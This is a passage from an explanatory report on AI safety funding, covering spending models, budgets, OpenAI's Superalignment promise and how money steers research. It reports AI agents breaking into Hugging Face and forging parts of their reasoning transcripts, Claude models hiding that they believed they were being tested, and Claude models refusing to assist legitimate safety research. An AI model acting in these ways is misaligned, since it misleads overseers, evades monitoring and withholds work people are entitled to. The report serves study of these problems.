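Philanthropists also have to choose between spending now and investing the money to spend more later. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled this choice in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with the worst outcomes of AI. In their model, a single funder starts with $4 billion and can buy research and influence over how developers build AGI. Research includes knowledge, trained people and safe models, while influence comes through personal connections or laws.

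The funder's savings grow, at first by 20% a year. But influence gets more expensive as others compete for it, and money left over when AGI arrives is useless. Spending everything at once is wasteful too, because each extra dollar in a given year buys less. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, where the first efforts barely change it, later ones raise it steeply, and the last add little.

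Cook and Corlouer calculated what share of its capital the funder should spend each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030. The years at the top of the table are those by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders were then spending at most 3% a year, less than any figure in the table. Shorter timelines always call for faster spending, but a harder problem can call for slower or faster spending, depending on the timeline. If the problem is hard and AGI is decades away, the funder does best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is close, the funder has no time to save and does best to spend the money at once.

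Several forecasters now expect AGI, or AI that can replace the best human researchers, within a year or two. The shortest wait in the table is eight years. A funder who shares the forecasters' view should presumably spend more than 35% a year, although diminishing returns would still limit how much it could usefully spend in a month. The model also supports keeping a reserve. If funders could recognise that AGI was about to arrive and spend a tenth of their money over the last six months, their results would be 36% better than with no warning.

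Coefficient thinks money that organisations receive today is worth more than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It also expects much more philanthropic money to arrive and wants organisations to be ready to use it.

Savings can also be lost. Cook and Corlouer published their model in October 2022 and named Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation as one of two crucial funders. His business collapsed the next month. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) estimates that FTX's main charitable fund had given AI safety about $32 million by then, and recipients had to return some of it.

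The model includes its own guess about how much spending reduces the risk. Multiplying the starting fortune by ten, which adds $36 billion, cuts the chance of failure from about 68% to 33%, or roughly in half. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, removes only a quarter of the danger. Neither estimate is based on measurements. The first implies that governments should spend tens of billions at once, and the second implies that they should spend very little.

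### What funders spent in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic spending is the best documented. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for small grants, gives the following figures as of 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
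| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

The totals include some double counting, because funders give to each other, and some of the money isn't for AI safety in a narrow sense. Coefficient counts $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025, about twice the $168 million it committed in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also counts protection against biological and cyber attacks and work on AI's effects on young people. It had not published a list of these grants by November. Even so, philanthropic spending has probably about tripled in a year.

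Governments spend much less through their specialist institutes. Britain's science department, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for its AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029–30, which will buy less each year because of inflation.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. A letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), gives its share of NIST's money as $10 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives $11 million and a plan to raise this to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, though partly to promote the adoption of American AI abroad. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers it far too small for the centre's duties. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than CAISI would receive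 in twenty years at any of these estimates of its present budget.

*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. It counts about $335 million in grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone, so it seems to have missed most of the philanthropic money. Governments do give some large grants outside their institutes, such as the Canadian and German money for Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, but not enough to match philanthropy.

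The largest unknown is how much AI developers themselves spend on safety. Developers employ many of the best-known safety researchers and own the models those researchers study, but their published accounts don't list safety spending separately. Anthropic spends just under $40 billion a year on compute. If 5% of that went to safety research, it would be just under $2 billion, more than all the philanthropists in the table expect to give in 2026. The actual share could be higher or much lower, so outsiders can't estimate the world's spending on AI safety to within several billion dollars.

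### Does capabilities research get 1,000 times more?

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a post summarizing Jones's paper, appears to compare the $290 billion or more that Jones recommends spending on safety with the few hundred million dollars that funders were spending. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) The post is one recent source for the common claim that the world spends a thousand times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe, but its ratio doesn't include spending on capabilities. The ratio also depends on the model with the mismatched units.

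Growiec and Prettner quote a 2022 estimate that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while "billions" went to advancing capabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord, cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, put safety spending that year at $10 million to $50 million. Spending a thousand times as much on capabilities would have meant $10 billion to $50 billion. That ratio may have been roughly right in 2020 if Ord's lowest figure was correct, but if safety spending was $50 million, a ratio of about 100 fits "billions" better.

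For 2025, philanthropists and the British and American institutes together spent about $670 million. The ratio depends mainly on what one compares with this.

- The capital spending of five large technology companies was about $450 billion, or 670 times as much, though a good part of that wasn't for AGI research.
- OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $12 billion on compute for research, or 18 times as much. If the other three large developers spent in proportion to the chips they used, the ratio for all five would be around 40.

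Research compute is the fairer comparison. It leaves out salaries, which would raise the ratio, but counting the developers' own safety work as safety would lower it. Growiec and Prettner also cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, or one for every 30 to 100 papers on other subjects. The evidence for 2025 therefore fits a ratio in the tens, or perhaps the low hundreds, much better than one of 1,000, though even a ratio of 40 could alarm people who think AGI might kill everyone.

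### A third of research budgets

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, appeared in *Science* in 2024.

The five developers spent roughly $28 billion on research compute in 2025, so the rule would have produced about $9 billion for safety. That is about 14 times what philanthropists and the two institutes spent, but only 3% of the $310 billion that Jones suggests. A developer could start almost immediately by giving its safety researchers more chips, which would avoid some of the delay that philanthropists face in finding founders. There would still be a shortage of people who can use the chips well.

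Nobody derived the one-third figure from an estimate of the risk or of what safety research can achieve. The rule also ties safety spending to capabilities spending. If a developer doubles both, safety researchers get twice the money but may have less time before the next dangerous model arrives. A developer that slowed down and cut its capabilities research could also cut its safety research and still comply. A minimum safety budget would prevent that, and a minimum wait between models, such as the one Dario Amodei has proposed, would protect the time researchers have.

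Companies would also have an incentive to relabel existing work. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety research by most definitions, and it also makes the product easier to sell. "Ethical use" is an even broader category. An auditor could easily check a company's total but would have to make many difficult judgements about what belonged in it.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", to be used over those four years.

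OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute "to date", which was much less than a fifth of its future compute. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of what it has today will be less than 1% of what it has in three years. Even so, the commitment was large for 2023, when few safety researchers had access to big clusters.

The team apparently never received it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that its compute never came close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. Sutskever left too, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into its four-year programme, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups.

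Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI had never said how much compute the 20% amounted to or when the team would get it. Managers could put off each request without clearly breaking the promise, because the team could still have received everything in the fourth year. If OpenAI had pledged a stated number of chip-hours each quarter and had an outside auditor confirm delivery, it would have been clear within months whether the company was keeping its promise.

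## How does the money change what researchers study?

Whoever pays for chips and salaries strongly influences which questions researchers can pursue, in AI safety and in AI generally. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, had four years to solve its problem but never received the chips it needed. This influence is hard to measure because a promising subject attracts both money and researchers, and some of those researchers would have come without the money.

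### Has AI research become narrower?

A technology that gets ahead early can crowd out alternatives that might have turned out better, as the petrol engine did to steam and electric cars. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in AI. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from a large public archive, picked out the ones about AI, and used software to sort their contents into more than 500 topics. They then calculated how diverse the field was each year. One of their three measures is

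diversity = sum of *p*<sub>i</sub> × *p*<sub>j</sub> × *d*<sub>ij</sub> over all pairs of topics

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> and *p*<sub>j</sub> are the shares of research on two topics, and *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between them, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. If a field has only two topics, at a distance of 1, an even split gives a diversity of 0.25, while a 90/10 split gives 0.09.

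Diversity on this measure rose sharply after 2012, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) took off. It levelled off from 2017, although the number of papers kept growing fast. Klinger and colleagues call this broadly consistent with a narrowing, but it looks more like a plateau.

They also found that papers with a company author covered a narrower range of subjects than an equal number of other papers. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommender systems and making better use of GPUs, while universities did more work on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics. The contrast is weaker between individual organisations. After allowing for how much each of 188 organisations published, the difference was statistically clear on only two of nine versions of the measures in the simplest model. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the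 narrowest, and they also work with companies more than most universities do.

Companies could narrow the field without writing most of the papers if other researchers follow their lead. Papers involving companies received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for the rest, and still received about twice as many after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for date and subject. But the study can't show that company money caused the plateau. Companies may have just chosen the methods that worked best. Klinger and colleagues also accept that some diversity is unhealthy, such as when academics stick to old techniques out of habit or for lack of equipment.

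Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that nearly 70% of people finishing doctorates in AI in 2020 went to work in industry, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were in fact getting "priced out". *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that training costs had become too high for university laboratories to bear alone.

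Later figures show a similar pattern. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, though universities still produced the most highly cited research. By the end of 2025, five developers together were using somewhere between 38% and 51% of the world's working AI chips. Klinger's study would also be harder to repeat today, because it covers only papers that companies choose to post, and OpenAI's founders had decided by 2016 to share less as they got closer to AGI.

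### The dispute over AGI as a "north star"

A shared goal can steer researchers even where no company pays them. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that this particular goal leads the field into six traps:

- People who use the term appear to agree on a goal when they don't.
- A vague goal makes it easy to decide after an experiment that it succeeded.
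- Political and ethical choices pass for technical ones.
- Incentives or luck can decide which goals win, whatever their merits.
- Researchers building "general" systems put off deciding what the systems are for.
- Most of the people whom AI will affect, and experts in most other subjects, have little say.

Of the traps that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, the one about incentives has most to do with money. They cite a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That threshold can be checked against financial accounts, but a company could meet it with a product of little scientific interest, while a system that cured a rare disease would contribute little toward it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to name specific goals, pursue many of them at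 once, and spread compute more evenly among them instead of putting most of it into AGI.

They admit they can't rule out that a better definition would solve these problems. But they argue that the word now evokes so much hope and fear that people can use it to support demands for more power and resources, however carefully researchers define it.

The record of general methods is a more serious challenge. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, until someone overtakes them with a general method that uses much more compute. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and a single OpenAI model's progress on 372 mathematics problems looks like another. If he is right, a funder who divided the world's compute equally among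 a hundred specialised projects could make slower progress on most of them.

Sutton's argument is about methods, though, while the north-star paper is about goals, so a funder can accept most of *The Bitter Lesson* and still pay for particular results. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, used neural networks for one scientific purpose, predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers also built in a good deal of biology, and two of them won a share of a Nobel Prize for the system.

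The history of neural networks supports both sides. They were the general method that eventually prevailed, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the field neglected them for decades while industry put its money into expert systems, and they caught on partly because chips designed for video games happened to suit them. This is a good reason to keep funding some unfashionable research, but a weaker reason to blame the term AGI for where the money goes now. Anthropic already earns its revenue from systems that fall short of AGI, and it would presumably keep building bigger ones if nobody used the word.

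### How capabilities money reaches safety research

Safety research makes up a small part of the field, and much of it happens inside the companies whose systems it is meant to make safe. Their spending on capabilities could influence this research by determining who can study the strongest models, drawing researchers away with high pay, favouring work that also improves products, and setting its deadlines.

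The most direct evidence concerns what researchers can get access to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and on a message board the agents had used. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. This mattered because the agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR judged that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better forgeries it had missed.

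The investigators were therefore limited to what the agents had written. Henry notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages. He also accepts that today's tools for looking inside a model might not have worked on such a complicated episode. Better access would have allowed more experiments but might not have produced an explanation.

Public bodies can sometimes get access to a model earlier. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before Anthropic released it, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Such work depends on the developer's consent, so a researcher who wants to be invited back has some reason to choose questions the developer finds acceptable. Whether any researcher has done so is unknown.

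Salaries clearly lead researchers to change employers. But the figures from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson cover all of AI, and there is little evidence about safety research beyond testimony and inference, such as David Karpf's expectation that poorly paid evaluators will soon apply for jobs at the companies they evaluate. Showing that pay also changes what researchers study would require comparing their work before and after they moved. Klinger and colleagues suggested a study of this kind for researchers going from universities to industry.

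Companies also pay to train newcomers. Two of the papers discussed below came out of Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in safety research, and one of them describes a test based on proposals that earlier fellows had presented. A person's first project probably affects what they work on later. But money doesn't fully determine researchers' choices, since Joe Benton, a co-author of the paper describing that test, left Anthropic for METR at about the time it appeared.

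AI companies' own descriptions of their research show that it overlaps with product work. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for example, says that the team studies the risks of AI models and also develops the "ideal persona" for Claude. Its *Societal Impacts* team studies how AI affects people and uses the findings to improve models and products. This overlap isn't necessarily bad, because an assistant that doesn't deceive its users is both safer and easier to sell.

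The greater danger is that a company will neglect research that would delay a product or embarrass the company. The evidence for this is again testimony. Jan Leike said that his team at OpenAI had struggled to get compute, and Yoshua Bengio thinks that safety work loses out when it conflicts with shipping the next model. We can't tell from either account what a company would have funded if it had nothing to sell. Companies do sometimes publish unflattering research. Anthropic, for example, has published evidence that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't say so.

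Companies are more open about deadlines. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic writes that automating alignment research is becoming more important "to let safety research keep pace" as AI begins to build itself. The company also sets target dates for some safety goals. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 2027 to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The method had to find at least as many jailbreaks as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October.

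That deadline may well have done some good, and it doesn't prove that the pace of model development set the date. The goal was unusually easy to check, and a manager who has to report progress by January will find it easier to choose such a goal than to ask whether anyone could control a much more intelligent system.

### Interpretability turns to the next 18 months

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic's team spent years working towards a full explanation by breaking models into parts that people can understand and describing how those parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

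Lindsey's reasons are about safety. Developers now monitor models largely by reading what they write, including their reasoning, and this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers, have also created demand for investigators who can find out why a model did something.

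The long-term programme also had scientific trouble. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary language is going better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, by training two copies of a model together. The first turns a set of activations, the numbers inside the network at a given moment, into a written description. The second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried most of the information.

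Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and discovered that the model believed it was being tested but hadn't said so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would help directly. The team wrote that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, such as long chains of reasoning by agents in complicated settings.

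None of this shows a commercial motive, since a university team with the same disappointing results might have made the same choice. Money influenced the choice less directly, because heavy spending produced models that are harder to interpret before researchers could explain the older ones. That made quick tools more valuable than a full explanation in ten years. Choosing quick tools is sensible for each team, but it would be more worrying if every well-equipped team did so, because these tools don't fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and somebody may need that explanation.

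### Ten failures that AI agents could reduce

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI could do some safety research by itself. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks.

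An agent worked on one failure at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the scores on public tests and tried again. Chen and colleagues measured a method's success by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. If a model started at 60% and finished at 80%, the method had closed half the gap.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' other abilities. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to develop them for the same tests, did worse. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

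The comparison is slightly uneven, because an agent can run experiment after experiment while a person has one working day. But that capacity is much of the agent's appeal to funders. A chip of this kind rents for a few dollars an hour, so each attempt costs very little apart from the fee for Claude, and a laboratory could run thousands of attempts at once.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public tests for them already existed, so the agent could use its score to check whether its last idea worked, without a person having to judge. They contrast these failures with harder problems, such as finding out what a model really knows, where people may fail to notice an agent's mistakes.

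The scores may measure fewer distinct traits than ten separate failures suggest. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues compared 192 language models on eight safety tests in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). Three underlying traits explained most of the differences between the models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A fix that carries over from one test to another may therefore have improved a single trait that both tests measure. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Chen and colleagues used longer conversations, which are a partial check on both problems.

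### Judging what to study

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could help decide which safety research is worth doing. They had Claude write 135 research proposals and asked ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score them. Models then had to pick the preferred proposal in each of 92 pairs where a researcher had clearly preferred one.

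| | Agreement with the researchers' choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Best model (Claude Fable 5) | 60% |
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |

Almost every model scored within the range that guessing could produce. Each score had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the test gives little evidence about which model is best. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

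Only Fable 5 consistently did better when it used more compute on each answer. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest, according to the paper by Baig and colleagues. Some models changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

One of the models' weaknesses may be easy to fix with better training. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to give much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, but the models gave it a lot of weight anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. That is far worse than guessing, so the model has a consistent preference that differs from the researchers', which training might correct.

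The human standard is also shaky. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% on judgements in which they had strong confidence, and it was higher still when Baig and colleagues excluded close calls. If experts barely agree on what good safety research looks like, a model could disagree with them and be right. Someone would have to carry out both proposals to find out, and even that might not settle the question.

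### Can compute buy safety research quickly?

These results suggest that a developer could buy some safety work within weeks. When there is a good test for a failure, agents can search for a fix day and night, and more chips let them try more ideas. But such work may be only part of what is needed.

Suppose a safety project takes ten months, with five spent running experiments and five spent deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster, the project takes five and a half months, and even instantaneous experiments would only reduce that to five. Once the experiments are fast, a funder would gain more from better judgement than from extra chips.

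Capabilities research may not have this bottleneck to the same degree. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models chose experiments on eight fixed problems in AI development. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as a human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's. But the problems came with scores, as most attempts to make a model more capable do.

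Work outside AI safety shows the same split. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat different pattern in *IdeaTaste*, which compared research proposals by AI agents with what researchers went on to publish. The agents matched the broad directions researchers already favoured, which is different from finding better ones, and fell far behind on concrete approaches.

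If a developer gave capabilities research and safety research the same amount of extra compute, capabilities research would probably speed up more than the parts of safety research that are hardest to measure. A rule that fixes safety's share of the research budget, such as the one-third that Bengio and his colleagues proposed, wouldn't prevent this.

Automated safety research also needs models that will not refuse the work. Souly and colleagues placed four frontier models in the role of coding assistants at an AI company and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage safety work. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in some of the research. Such refusals could delay a team that relied on these assistants, and buying more chips would not fix the problem.

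### What independent and public money pays for

Outside funders can support research on questions that a developer has little reason to ask. The government-funded AI Security Institute, for instance, produced the study that found overlapping safety tests. The study found that about ten well-chosen questions could replace several of the tests and cut the cost of running them by 97% to 99%, which should help small evaluators most. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that began with £15 million in July 2025 and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI is among the contributors, so public programmes can include company money too.

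Philanthropists pay for outside checks too. Before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better tests of what AI systems can do, because it thought such tests weren't on track to play the role governments and companies expected. It offered $200,000 to $5 million per project, over six months to two years. It has since made much larger grants, such as the one to Resolution. The Canadian and German money for LawZero supports an attempt to build AI differently from the frontier developers, which is closer to the variety that Klinger and colleagues wanted.

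A $5 million grant would cover Anthropic's compute for little more than an hour, but some independent research needs far less. Experiments like those of Chen and colleagues need one chip for half an hour and models that anyone can download. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also released their code, along with translation tools for popular open models. Outsiders doing this kind of work are short of people more than chips. More people and chips won't help them study the strongest unreleased models unless a developer gives them access.

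Public funders are also the most likely source of money for the long-term interpretability work that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have cut back. Klinger and colleagues recommend investing patiently in methods that lag behind today. The main technique for training neural networks was a mathematical curiosity for decades, until computers became fast enough to make it useful. Patience is hard to ask for when some forecasters expect AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027, since a grant that produces results in 2036 would then come too late. But those forecasts could be wrong by many years, and the companies' safety teams already work on the assumption that there isn't much time.
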